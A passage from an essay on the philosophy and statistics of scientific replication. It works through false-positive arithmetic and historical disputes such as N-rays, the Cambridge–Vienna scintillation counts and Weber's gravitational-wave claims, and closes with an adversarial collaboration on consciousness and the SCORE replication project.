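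Goodman and Greenland's other main objection was to the bias term. With u at 10 per cent and R at 0.11, no more than 53 per cent of positive findings can be true, however large the studies are. They called the argument partly circular because, in Ioannidis's estimates, the probability that a finding was true passed 50 per cent only for the kinds of study that he had given at least an even chance to begin with. Ioannidis answered that many studies have documented strong bias, and that a field must bring u below R before its findings can be more likely true than false. He is right about the algebra, but the model takes the amount of bias as an input, so it cannot show that bias is that common.

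Ioannidis also disagreed with Goodman and Greenland about "hot" fields, where many teams test the same hypothesis. Suppose ten teams independently test each of the 1,000 hypotheses. Nearly all of the 100 true ones will get at least one positive result, but so will about 361 of the 900 false ones. Someone who knows only that at least one team got a positive result should therefore put the chance that the hypothesis is true at 22 per cent. Goodman and Greenland replied that the proportion of false results among all positive results stays the same however many teams there are, which is also correct. Ioannidis's figure applies when people don't see the negative results, which is often the case.

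Other researchers have tried to estimate the false positive rate from published p-values. *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true* (2013) covers the abstracts of 77,430 papers in five leading medical journals and puts the rate at 14 per cent. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, used a different method on clinical trials in top journals and got 13 per cent, or less than 5 per cent with a significance threshold of .01. They also found clear signs that journals favour positive results.

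These estimates contradict the title less than they seem to. Ioannidis had estimated that about 85 per cent of findings from good randomised trials are true, so 13 per cent false is roughly what he predicted for them. The five journals publish some of the strongest studies in medicine, and we cannot assume that small laboratory studies are as reliable. On this evidence, "most" is probably wrong for leading medical journals and unproven for research as a whole. In *How to Make More Published Research True* (2014), Ioannidis wrote that "many" findings are "false or exaggerated", which is easier to defend.

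### What a second study adds

If other researchers repeat all 125 positive studies with new data, the same power and no shared mistakes, 64 of the 80 true findings succeed again, along with only about two of the 45 false ones. About 97 per cent of the findings that succeed twice are therefore true.

Among the findings that fail the repeat, 16 are true and about 43 are false, so a failure lowers the chance that the original claim is true from 64 to 27 per cent. That is a big drop, but it doesn't refute the claim, because more than a quarter of the failures are real effects that the second study missed.

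The same sums are quicker with odds. The odds that a hypothesis is true start at 1 to 9. Each positive result multiplies them by the power divided by the threshold, here 80/5 or 16, so they rise to 16 to 9 and then to 256 to 9. Each failure multiplies them by 20/95, or about 0.21. Small studies provide weaker evidence because they have less power. At 20 per cent power, a success multiplies the odds by only 4, so two such successes count as much as one at 80 per cent power. If a study with 20 per cent power fails to repeat one of the 125 findings, the chance that the finding is true only falls from 64 to 60 per cent.

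Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) extended Ioannidis's formula to several successes in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. If one hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, and at least three of ten studies with 80 per cent power succeed, the claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If only one hypothesis in 10,000 is true, the claim's chance is below 1 per cent even with the same successes. They assumed that the studies were identical and independent and that nobody had hidden any failures.

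People who start out nearly certain need more evidence to change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Earp and Trafimow in which an admirer of a researcher initially thinks the researcher's result is 50 times as likely to be true as false. One failed replication that is half as likely if the result is true as if it is false lowers those odds to 25 to 1. After ten failures of varying quality, the admirer thinks the result is more likely false than true. If each replication had 80 per cent power, three independent failures would be enough.

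Replicators can be biased too. In the version of the example with 10 per cent bias, a successful unbiased repeat raises the share of true findings from 39 to 91 per cent. If the replicators report false successes as often as the original researchers did, the share rises only to 78 per cent. McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, built a mathematical model of a research community and also found that replication can gradually separate true hypotheses from false ones, but that whatever makes first findings unreliable makes replications unreliable as well. In their model, the false positive rate and the share of tested hypotheses that are true mattered most.

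### When both studies share a flaw

In the unbiased example, chance is the only source of false positives, and it rarely produces the same one twice. Many real errors are more like those from the faulty thermometer, which gives wrong readings to everyone who borrows it.

Suppose that 15 of the 45 false positives come from a flaw of this kind, which every exact copy of the study shares. All 15 succeed again, along with one or two of the other 30. About 16 or 17 false findings then remain alongside the 64 true ones, so a successful repeat raises the share of findings that are true from 64 per cent to only about 80, instead of 97. A second successful copy lowers it to 77 per cent, because the flaw produces a positive result every time while a real effect shows up only four times in five.

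A study that uses a different method without the flaw can provide much stronger evidence, even if it is less sensitive. The table gives the chance that one of the 125 positive findings is true after each kind of second study.

| Second study | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy that shares the flaw, 80% power | 80% | 36% |
| Different method, 80% power | 97% | 27% |
| Different method, 50% power | 95% | 48% |
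| Different method, 20% power | 88% | 60% |

A successful replication by a new method is more convincing than a successful exact copy, even if the new method is crude and has only 20 per cent power. A failure with such a method is only weak evidence against the claim, and an exact copy with good power is more informative when it fails. These figures assume that the new method has no serious flaw of its own and tests the same claim, and critics can always dispute those assumptions. The figure of 15 is also invented, and in real research nobody knows how many false positives come from shared flaws.

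Shared flaws may be common. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that as a field matures, its members increasingly use the same data, methods and assumptions and work with the same people. Their results then agree more often and they become more confident, even though their studies are less independent. The philosopher William Wimsatt called this "illusory robustness".

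Independence can also be hard to arrange. Duede and Evans mention a type of gas laser that, as of 1975, nobody had managed to build without help from someone who had built one before. A laboratory that learns a technique from the original team may also learn the team's mistakes, while one that works alone may fail for lack of skill. Scientists also need some shared training to trust each other's work. Because complete independence is unrealistic, replicators do better to ask which mistake could have produced the result and change whatever would have caused that mistake.

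### Norton's objection

Some philosophers doubt that replication has any general evidential value to calculate. In *Replicability of Experiment*, Norton (2015) argues that no universal principle connects a successful replication with a true result. In his view, how strongly a replication supports a result depends on background facts about how the effect would appear in that particular case if it were real, and about what else could produce the same reading. Repeating an experiment with new people and equipment helps rule out other causes, but it does not directly test whether a real effect would appear in that way.

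In one of his cases, replication worked as the textbooks say. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked stomach inflammation and ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. The editors of *The Lancet* wanted to publish their full paper but could not find reviewers who believed it until another scientist repeated the work in his own laboratory and told them.

In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a bench-top cell at ordinary temperatures, a claim known as cold fusion. A panel advising the US Department of Energy listed five experiments that had found excess heat and thirteen that had not. Five successes might otherwise have justified much more work, but the panel gave them little weight because of what physicists already knew about fusion. Fusion on that scale should release about a billion times as many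 neutrons as the chemists had reported. One physicist calculated that that many neutrons would have killed everyone in the room.

In the other two cases, scientists went against the usual rule. In 1925 Dayton Miller, the president of the American Physical Society, reported a wind of "ether", the medium once thought to carry light. This contradicted the Michelson-Morley experiment, which had found none, and threatened Einstein's theory of relativity. Einstein suspected that small temperature differences in the apparatus had affected the readings. The physicist Hans Thirring noticed that about 95 per cent of Miller's readings pointed north-west, whereas a wind from a fixed direction in space should change compass direction as the Earth turns. Physicists continued to accept the earlier result, and in 1955 a re-analysis linked Miller's readings to temperature.

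In the last case, two randomised trials, in 1988 and 1999, found that heart patients did better when strangers prayed for them. Many people, including some religious scholars, thought that such trials could not show anything. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a trial in which the prayers took place years after the patients had left hospital, and it also found that the patients prayed for had shorter stays. He later explained that it was a spoof, meant to show that a trial cannot change our minds if the idea it tests had practically no chance of being true.

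The calculation can account for much of this. If none of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, 50 would still come out positive, and two or three of those would survive an independent repeat. Norton is right that a repeat has no fixed value, because the prior odds, the power and the risk of a shared flaw all depend on what scientists know about the case. The calculation is still useful because two people who disagree about cold fusion can use it to find out which of these numbers they disagree about.

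A more serious problem for Norton is that the background facts may be wrong. Doctors once thought they knew that bacteria could not live in stomach acid. If that had been a good enough reason to ignore repeats, Marshall and Warren would have got nowhere. *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction*, a reply to Norton, argues that scientists use replication to find out which background facts they can rely on. Its example is metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors in Europe have prescribed since 1958 because it kept working in trials, although its exact molecular target is still unknown. The general point seems right, but the example does not quite refute Norton, because he requires only "some possibility" that a treatment could work, and a drug with an active ingredient meets that condition.

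### Research that nobody can repeat

In *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, Leonelli (2018) argues that replication suits some kinds of research much better than others. It suits clinical trials, where researchers control the conditions tightly and compare the results statistically. Experiments on mice are harder to control, because small differences in food, bedding or light can change the outcome. Leonelli thinks a repeat with a different result can be especially valuable here, since it may reveal a condition that nobody knew was important. Archaeologists and others who work with unique or perishable material often cannot repeat a study. They rely instead on the expectation that any skilled person with the same material would have found something similar. Anthropologists who live among the people they study do not expect another researcher's findings to be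 similar.

Leonelli also worries that if funders demand repeatable results everywhere, researchers may write general protocols and leave out the local details that explain why results vary. The sociologist Harry Collins accepts that replication often fails in practice but wants to keep it as an ideal for all of science. Leonelli rejects that ideal too.

Her argument works well against a blanket rule but is less convincing as a reason to trust unchecked results. The expectation that another expert would have seen the same thing may be wrong, and researchers can often test it. Two radiologists can read the same scan independently, and two archaeologists can date the same bone.

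Some events happen only once. In February 1987 astronomers saw a star explode in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near our own. Physicists learned a great deal from this supernova because several instruments recorded it in different ways, although a strict reading of Popper's rule about "non-reproducible single occurrences" would give it no significance for science. Theory predicted that the star's collapsing core would release a burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, before the light of the explosion emerged. Detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union together recorded about two dozen neutrinos at around the same time, a few hours before anyone first saw the light. A detector under Mont Blanc reported a separate burst nearly five hours earlier, but the others did not confirm it, and most physicists doubt that it came from the supernova.

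Independent instruments thus served much the same purpose as independent repeats, and the same arithmetic applies. If two detectors each give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both will do so together only one time in 400. Leonelli herself recommends comparing evidence from different sources and methods, which is known as triangulation. Like replication, it fails if the sources share a flaw.

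In *What Is a Replication?* (2020), the philosopher Edouard Machery treats an experiment as a set of samples. Experimenters sample participants from a population, and they may also sample their materials or settings from a wider range. A replication takes a fresh sample of one or more of these to test whether the experiment is reliable, meaning that it would give the same result with a different sample. This is separate from whether the experiment is valid, meaning that it shows what its authors say it shows. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid. For this reason, Machery thinks the term "conceptual replication" is confused and that scientists should drop it.

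In the running example, an exact repeat of a study tests new people with the same methods, so it exposes most of the 30 chance errors but none of the other 15. Astronomers could not repeat the 1987 supernova, but they could compare readings from different detectors.

Machery's account also shows why people argue about whether a study counts as a replication. If the power posing claim covers expansive postures in general, the two postures from 2010 were only a sample, and a study of other postures would be a replication. If it covers only those two, a study of other postures tests a different claim. The original authors have to say how widely their claim applies, but they often do not. The account gives no figure for how far a successful replication should raise our confidence, so we still need the arithmetic.

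### Choosing what to replicate

If every study cost the same, repeating all 125 positive results in the example would cost an eighth as much as the original 1,000 studies. That is good value, because it raises the share of true findings from 64 to 97 per cent. But few funders pay for replication on this scale, so someone has to choose which results to repeat.

Whether to repeat a study depends first on whether the result could change a decision. A finding with a 64 per cent chance of being true would rise to 97 per cent after a success or fall to 27 per cent after a failure, which may well decide whether anyone should act on it. A finding that has already succeeded twice would still have about an 86 per cent chance of being true after one failure, so a third study is less urgent. A single hit from the schizophrenia search would rise from 0.12 per cent to only about 1.4 per cent after an independent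 success, so a stricter threshold is a better way to thin out such hits before anyone repeats them. Ioannidis similarly recommends large studies for claims that are already fairly likely, because a success would nearly settle them, and for broad ideas, because a failure could count against much of a field.

The stakes of a result matter as much as the odds that it is true. Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, discuss a new vaccine that billions of people may receive after small early trials. Large repeated trials are worth their cost in this case, because an error about side effects could harm many people. They also suggest giving priority to results that affect the public or government policy, especially surprising ones. A surprising claim is less likely to be true, so a repeat will probably fail, and learning this early can prevent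 harm. They wonder whether disproving the fraudulent claim that vaccines cause autism more quickly might have reduced the distrust that followed.

It is less clear whether scientists can leave the choice to their ordinary judgement. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, the psychologist Richard Shiffrin argues that they mostly can, because ignoring most unlikely results and following up the few that seem important is a normal part of research. His colleague E.-J. Wagenmakers fears that if journals publish implausible claims on weak evidence, false findings will become so common that nobody can tell which results are worth pursuing. The arithmetic partly supports Wagenmakers. If one hypothesis in ten is true, most positive results are real and following one up is usually worthwhile, but if only one in a hundred is true, about 86 per cent of positive results are false.

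Replicators also have to choose what kind of repeat to run. If the original study was small and its p-value was close to .05, chance is the main worry, and a larger copy of the same study is the best test. If the original study was large and its p-value was very low, chance is an unlikely explanation, and another copy would mostly waste money. The remaining doubt is about the method, so the replicators should change the method.

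## What does criticism catch that repetition misses?

Changing the method helps only if someone has worked out which part of it might be at fault. People who repeat an experiment are often badly placed to do this, because they learned it from its authors and expect the same result. A critic who thinks the result is wrong has more reason to look for the fault.

### N-rays

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He reported that the rays passed through wood and aluminium, that a prism could bend them, and that they slightly brightened a small electric spark or a faintly glowing screen. Observers judged the change in brightness by eye in a dark room.

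In a 1980 article, the historian Mary Jo Nye estimated that about 100 scientists and doctors published some 300 papers on Blondlot's rays between 1903 and 1906, and that at least 40 people reported seeing the effect. The 300 include papers by sceptics, so the number of confirmations was smaller. Leading physicists in Germany and Britain looked for the rays and saw nothing. Their failures did little damage to his claim, because Blondlot could reply that seeing the rays took practice and that an observer must not strain or stare straight at the light.

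The American physicist R. W. Wood visited Nancy in September 1904. He offered to put his hand in the path of the N-rays while an observer watched the screen and said when it dimmed. The observer never got it right, and reported changes while Wood's hand was still. Blondlot also showed him an aluminium prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, and read off the positions where a thin luminous strip grew brighter. Wood quietly removed the prism in the dark. The readings stayed the same, although there should have been no spectrum without the prism. He reported this in *Nature* that month, and interest in N-rays soon collapsed outside France.

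Wood had turned the demonstration into a blind test, in which the observer does not know which condition is being tested. Blondlot's supporters had repeated his experiment many times, but they knew when the light ought to brighten, so their repetitions all had the same crucial flaw. A French journal later proposed a more formal test, in which Blondlot would say which of two sealed boxes contained a source of the rays. He declined, saying the phenomena were too delicate.

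### Counting flashes in Cambridge and Vienna

In the 1920s, laboratories in Cambridge and Vienna had a dispute in which both took precautions against error and both made mistakes. That makes it more instructive than the N-ray case, which is easy to see as a story about credulous people.

By the early 1920s Rutherford and James Chadwick, his colleague at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, had used alpha particles to knock protons (hydrogen nuclei) out of five light elements besides nitrogen. They detected the protons with a zinc sulphide screen, which gives a tiny flash, or scintillation, when a fast particle hits it. An observer had to count the flashes through a microscope.

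*James Chadwick* (Weiner, 1969) records Chadwick's memories of this work. The counters sat in a dark box for about half an hour to let their eyes adjust, while an assistant set up the radioactive source. Chadwick had them count for a minute at a time, rest, and stop after a certain amount each day. He thought it was very easy to imagine flashes, and he tested research students to find reliable ones. A student who joined the laboratory in 1927 recalled in Europhysics News (1982) that the experiments were tedious and not very accurate.

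In 1923 Hans Pettersson, a Swedish oceanographer at the Institute for Radium Research in Vienna, and his colleague Gerhard Kirsch reported that alpha particles released protons from beryllium, lithium, magnesium and silicon. Researchers at Cambridge had found no protons from these elements. Pettersson and Kirsch later added carbon and oxygen to their list, and came to believe that alpha particles could break up any element. This threatened Rutherford's model of the nucleus, in which only certain elements had loosely held protons, circling a central core like satellites. Pettersson thought the impact made the whole nucleus explode. *The Radioactivists* (Hughes, 1993) uses the laboratories' letters and notebooks to reconstruct the argument that followed.

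Two Cambridge students suggested that the people counting flashes in Vienna were mistaking unusually long-range alpha particles from the source for protons. Pettersson and Kirsch answered that nobody could confuse the two, because an alpha particle's flash was about six times as bright as a proton's. Rutherford and Chadwick then moved their detector to the side, out of the direct line of the source, and found protons from seven more elements, including magnesium and silicon. Vienna had therefore been right about two of its first four elements.

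The criticism also exposed a mistake at Cambridge. In 1920 Rutherford had announced a new particle with three times the mass of a proton and had built models of several nuclei from it. He and Chadwick did not examine the long-range particles from their source more carefully until they had to answer Vienna, and they then found that the new particle did not exist. Chadwick told Weiner that he had seen no sign of it in the runs he took part in, and had suspected the observations because the counters then had no proper routine.

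### Whose eyes were at fault?

Carbon became the main point of dispute. The Vienna group saw protons from it, while the Cambridge group saw practically none. Kirsch and Pettersson (1927), in *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch a-Partikeln* ("On the smashing of atoms by alpha particles"), argued that the Cambridge counters were missing faint flashes from slow protons. Since 1921, the Cambridge group had kept the same light-gathering power in its microscopes but enlarged the area of screen in view from 8 to 50 square millimetres. The Vienna group used brighter lenses and viewed only 10 square millimetres, or 3.2 in its most powerful instrument.

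They also blamed Cambridge's strong radium sources, whose gamma rays made the whole screen glow. In their own experiments with radium, the number of flashes for a given source strength often doubled or more as the glow faded. They preferred polonium because it gives off hardly any gamma rays. Their best argument came from Rutherford's own papers. His early control experiments had found no noticeable protons from aluminium, but he and Chadwick later used a better microscope and found that aluminium gave off more protons than nitrogen did.

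Chadwick ordered a new microscope and reported in 1926 that the flashes looked much brighter through it but that the counters saw about the same number. He also checked the counters with a method from Germany. Two people watch the same screen through separate microscopes and press a key at each flash. If there are N flashes and the observers independently catch fractions a and b, they record aN and bN flashes and agree on abN. Suppose the first records 80 flashes, the second records 90, and 72 of these coincide. The first observer's efficiency is 72/90, or 80 per cent, the second's is 72/80, or 90 per cent, and the true number of flashes is 100.

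The method assumes that every recorded flash is real. If the second observer imagines ten more, the formula counts them as flashes that the first observer missed, which lowers the first observer's efficiency to only 72 per cent and puts the total at 111. So the method is a good test of whether counters overlook flashes, which was Vienna's accusation against Cambridge, but a poor test of whether they invent them. According to Hughes, Chadwick's notebook also shows that the test worked only at about 10 to 15 flashes a minute, less than half the usual rate. Chadwick did not publicise this difficulty, and in print he called the counters "trustworthy".

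In the spring of 1926, the Vienna researchers also used an outsider, the American physicist R. L. Hasche, to compare several microscopes. Kirsch and Pettersson considered him suitable because he had good eyes and almost no experience of counting, and so no expectation about the outcome. This was a sensible precaution, but Hasche was comparing only the microscopes, so his work could not reveal a fault in the people who normally used them.

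Several of Pettersson's colleagues backed his results with other apparatus. One of them, Georg Stetter, built an instrument that sorted the fragments by mass, but his results still depended on someone counting the fragments through a microscope as they landed on a zinc sulphide screen. Another colleague thought that photographs of particle tracks also showed carbon breaking up, and counting by eye cannot explain that.

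In 1927 two Berlin physicists, Walther Bothe and H. Fränz, tried to settle the matter with an electrical counter. They found protons from boron, nitrogen, magnesium and aluminium but not from carbon, and sided with Cambridge. Pettersson replied that their source was very weak and that they had also failed to detect protons from fluorine, sodium and silicon, which both laboratories agreed were there. This was a good objection, because a counter that missed those protons could also have missed protons from carbon.

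### Chadwick's test

Chadwick went to Vienna in December 1927. The discussions were loud and got nowhere until 12 December, when he took charge of an experiment while Pettersson was away. Young women did all the counting at the institute. Chadwick left the apparatus alone but decided the order of the counts himself. He jumped between settings, running the counters "up and down the scale like a cat on a piano", as he wrote to Rutherford, so that they could not anticipate what they ought to see.

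The experiment fired alpha particles at carbon. Chadwick could put enough material in front of the screen to stop scattered alpha particles but not protons, which travel further, or use less material and let both through. He could also cut off the alpha particles so that nothing hit the carbon.

| What could reach the screen | Absorber | Flashes in each 20-second count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
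| Scattered alpha particles and any protons | 1.2 mm | 13, 7, 11 | 10.3 |
| Protons only | 8.3 mm | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Protons only | 14.7 mm | 3, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.8 |
| Protons only | 36.3 mm | 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| Protons only | 76.6 mm | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Alpha particles cut off | | 1, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 2, 3 | 2.25 |

The counters could evidently see flashes, since they reported plenty when alpha particles were reaching the screen. But they reported at least as many "protons" when the alpha particles were cut off as when the carbon was being bombarded. Some of those flashes may have been real, perhaps from contamination, but they were not evidence that carbon was breaking up. Chadwick concluded only that there could not be much of an effect, and the numbers are too small to support anything stronger.

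Hughes puts less weight on the result. In his view, the Viennese had obtained consistent counts under their own rules, and Chadwick won by imposing Cambridge's. The test was one-sided, since nobody from Vienna put the Cambridge counters through the same trial. But the results with the alpha particles cut off are evidence against Vienna under any rules, because Pettersson also believed that carbon had to be bombarded before it would emit protons.

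An alpha particle from polonium has too little energy to knock a proton out of a carbon nucleus. It carries about 5.3 million electronvolts, and later measurements of nuclear masses show that the reaction needs at least 6.6 million. Nobody could have worked this out reliably in 1927. Pettersson used the best masses then available and calculated that the reaction was possible.

Stefan Meyer, the institute's director, was angry at first but then offered to retract the Vienna results publicly. Chadwick declined, and they agreed to drop the subject. Rutherford had always wanted to keep the dispute private. He had told Pettersson in 1924 that "it is better to discuss these divergences of view in private than in print". A public retraction would also have raised doubts about Cambridge's work, because much of the evidence for Rutherford's model of the atom came from counting flashes too.

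According to Hughes, nobody outside the two laboratories knew for almost two years that both had stopped trusting the method. Bothe and Fränz kept trying to settle the dispute, and by 1930 at least half a dozen laboratories were working on the problem, some drawn in by the disagreement. Their electrical counters replaced the human eye, which was a gain. But if Chadwick and Meyer had published Chadwick's result, they could have started from it, and other physicists could have examined it.

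### The experimenter's regress

Before Chadwick's visit, Cambridge and Vienna were in much the same position as Boyle and Huygens had been with their air pumps. Vienna reported protons from carbon and Cambridge did not, so judging which laboratory had the better counters depended on knowing whether carbon gave off protons. Each side could therefore blame the other's result on poor technique. Collins's main example of this regress was a dispute over gravitational waves.

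General relativity predicts that accelerating masses send out ripples in space. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them. *Persistent Evidential Discordance* (Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros, 2024) describes his detector, an aluminium bar about 1.5 metres long, hung by thin wires in a vacuum. A wave should make the bar ring, moving it by less than the width of an atomic nucleus. The random motion of the bar's own atoms also made it vibrate, so Weber used two bars and looked for moments when both rang at once. This happened considerably more often than chance predicted, even when the bars were far apart.

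From 1972 other laboratories reported results, and many found no gravitational waves. Weber could say that their detectors were not sensitive enough or that their analysis was bad. His critics could not point to a detector that everyone knew worked, because nobody had ever detected a gravitational wave or knew how strong one would be. Other critics of Weber joined him in criticising five of six experiments that found nothing. Collins argued that evidence alone did not compel physicists to reject Weber's claim, and that they had to decide whom to believe. Many had decided by 1975.

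Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that the physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's results. One was calibration, or giving an instrument a known signal to see whether it responds correctly. Weber's critics sent small electrical pulses into their bars, and their method of analysis detected these better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might have a different shape, which his method would detect better. So some of the critics also analysed their own data with his method, and still found nothing.

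Franklin also pointed to mistakes in Weber's work. Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another group's, but the two groups had recorded the time differently, and the signals were more than four hours apart. Another physicist found a programming error that accounted for most of the coincidences on one of Weber's tapes. Critics also suspected that Weber had adjusted the threshold for counting a signal until he got the largest excess of coincidences, and a computer simulation showed that this could produce a similar excess from noise alone.

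Collins had already discussed calibration and thought it could not break the circle. An electrical pulse is a good test only if it affects the bar in the same way as a gravitational wave, and that was part of the dispute. His argument seems right, though limited. Chadwick had the same problem when he tested his counters with protons knocked out of paraffin wax, because these were faster and easier to see than the slow protons the Vienna group accused him of missing.

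But Franklin's argument does not rest on calibration alone. Signals four hours apart are not simultaneous, whether or not gravitational waves exist. The prism in Nancy and the blocked alpha particles in Vienna were also good tests because believers and sceptics had to agree on what should happen. The regress is therefore a problem when each side only repeats its own experiment, and much less of one when a critic can find such a test. Franklin cannot guarantee that one always exists, and without it scientists may have to wait for a better instrument.

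In 2015 the LIGO detectors in the United States recorded gravitational waves from two merging black holes. LIGO was much more sensitive than Joseph Weber's bar detectors and would easily have picked up waves as strong and frequent as he had reported. In September 2010, a few LIGO scientists had secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues spent months analysing it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before they were told in March 2011 that the signal was fake. The exercise tested the scientists as well as the equipment, although the designers of the fake signal still had to assume what a real one would look like.

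### Blind testing in psychology

Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros compare Weber's case with a dispute in psychology. In 1996 John Bargh and his colleagues had students make sentences from jumbled words. Students given words associated with old age, such as "bingo" and "Florida", walked away more slowly afterwards than the others. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to replicate this effect. They suggested that it appeared only when the experimenters knew which group each student was in, and so might unintentionally have influenced the result.

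Bargh answered that Doyen's group was "incompetent or ill-informed" and that such experiments need skills that a written method does not convey. He could be right about the skill, but defenders of N-rays said the same. Doyen's criticism was more useful than a failure to replicate alone because it identified a cause that others could remove. If the effect is real, it should still appear when the experimenters do not know who is in which group.

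Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros think that when results keep conflicting, the cause is usually a systematic bias, and collecting more data in the same way will not resolve the conflict. They recommend tracing each side's evidence from the apparatus through the data processing to the final claim, to find where the two diverge. In Vienna, this would have led to the person at the microscope. The advice depends on scientists recording and sharing those steps, but Chadwick's published papers, for example, left out the doubts in his notebook.

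### Why critics need an answer

Chadwick's criticism of Vienna was good, but he delivered it in private. John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for open criticism in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that they cannot be wrong, and the opinion may be true. More often it is partly true and supplies something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view and hold it as a prejudice.

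Mill thought that people could not be as sure of Newton's physics if nobody had been allowed to question it. He also insisted that they must hear objections from people who believe them and will defend them as well as they can, not just from a teacher who rejects them. Pettersson fits this description rather well. He was wrong about carbon but right about magnesium and silicon, and he was stubborn enough to make Rutherford discover his own mistake.

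Open argument can also do harm. As Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros mention, people sometimes create disagreement on purpose to hide a scientific consensus and mislead the public. Mill's argument is little help in distinguishing such disagreement from useful criticism. It also barely addresses what happens after someone has spoken, and scientists can let critics speak and then ignore them.

The philosopher Helen Longino argues that data support a theory only with the help of background assumptions, and that people rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares. She concludes that a scientist cannot be objective alone. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she sets out four conditions for a community whose criticism works. It needs recognised venues, such as journals and meetings, where criticism has the same standing as original research. Its members must respond to criticism and change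 their views when they cannot answer it, which she calls "uptake". It needs public standards that critics can appeal to. It also needs "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that an argument does not win merely because its author is powerful.

The Cambridge-Vienna dispute only partly met these conditions. Both sides published in good journals, and each changed its apparatus in response to the other. But they had no agreed rules for counting flashes, and the decisive criticism was never published in a journal. The two sides also had unequal standing. A Cambridge physicist who wrote the Chemical Society's annual review of the subject told readers to side with "the more experienced investigators". Rutherford persuaded Pettersson to withdraw a paper, and Patrick Blackett, a Cambridge physicist, soon published a similar claim with supporting photographs.

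Longino tempers the equality she grants to viewpoints so that expertise still counts, and she gives critics duties too. They must appeal to standards the community shares and respond to the replies they get. Someone who repeats an objection after others have answered it, and ignores the answer, has no claim to be heard again. These limits are her reply to the objection that, if every viewpoint deserves a hearing, biologists might have to debate creationists for ever.

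This is a good answer to a lone crank, but it is harder to apply when the two sides disagree about whether anyone has answered the objection. Bargh thought he had answered Doyen, and Weber thought he had answered nearly everybody. Longino accepts that a community could also meet all four conditions and agree on something false. For her, a claim counts as knowledge only if it also fits its subject well enough for the purpose at hand, and a community finds out whether it does through open criticism.

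### An experiment designed by opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would count against each of them. This is meant to prevent arguments like Pettersson's with Bothe, in which the losing side finds fault with the experiment only after seeing the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was an early advocate of the method.

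In a large study published in *Nature* in April 2025, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness. Supporters of both theories helped design the study, and researchers committed to neither ran it. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find it mainly at the back of the brain.

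The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They recorded brain activity with scanners that track blood flow, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields and, in some patients with epilepsy, electrodes that surgeons had already placed inside the skull. According to workspace theory, the front of the brain should respond in a burst when a picture appears and again when it disappears. According to integrated information theory, areas at the back should stay active and synchronized for as long as the picture is there.

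Some of each theory's predictions failed. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, as integrated information theory predicted, but the areas there did not stay synchronized. The front of the brain carried some information about what people were seeing, as workspace theory predicted, but not all of it, and the expected burst of activity when the picture vanished was mostly missing.

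The two camps had agreed on the predictions but still disagreed about what the failures meant. Each could explain a missing result without giving up its theory, for instance by blaming the limits of the recordings. The argument spread beyond them after the results first became public in 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the tested predictions came from particular theorists and had little to do with the theory's central ideas, so even a success would not have supported it. Other researchers thought the label unfair, and researchers were still arguing about it in journals in 2025.

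Still, unlike Chadwick and Meyer, both camps put their names to results that counted against them, and anyone can examine the data. But their agreement could not protect the study from a weakness that neither camp objected to. All the pictures were easy to see, so the main experiment did not compare pictures people noticed with ones they missed. Some of the recorded brain activity may therefore have had nothing to do with consciousness.

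## How many published findings hold up when someone repeats them?

N-rays and power posing became famous because they failed, so they are a poor guide to how often published findings fail. To estimate the failure rate, researchers have to choose findings without regard to whether anyone doubts them, and repeat as many as they can.

The largest attempt to check published findings in the social sciences is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). According to The New York Times (2026), it began in 2019 and grew to include 865 researchers. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for it because the agency wanted software that could predict which claims would hold up, and needed real replications to test the predictions against. In April 2026 *Nature* published the project's main results in three papers, one each on replication, reproduction and robustness.

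### How SCORE chose and repeated its studies

For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Andrew Tyner and colleagues randomly selected 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018, balanced across journals and years, from 62 well-known journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They then randomly chose 1,500 of these papers as candidates for replication. Each of the 1,500 contained a positive result based on a statistical test of data about people, or about groups such as families and firms. In Science Friday's *Why so many studies can’t be replicated* (2026), Tim Errington, one of the project's leaders, gives the example of a question about whether being the victim of a crime makes people more active in politics.

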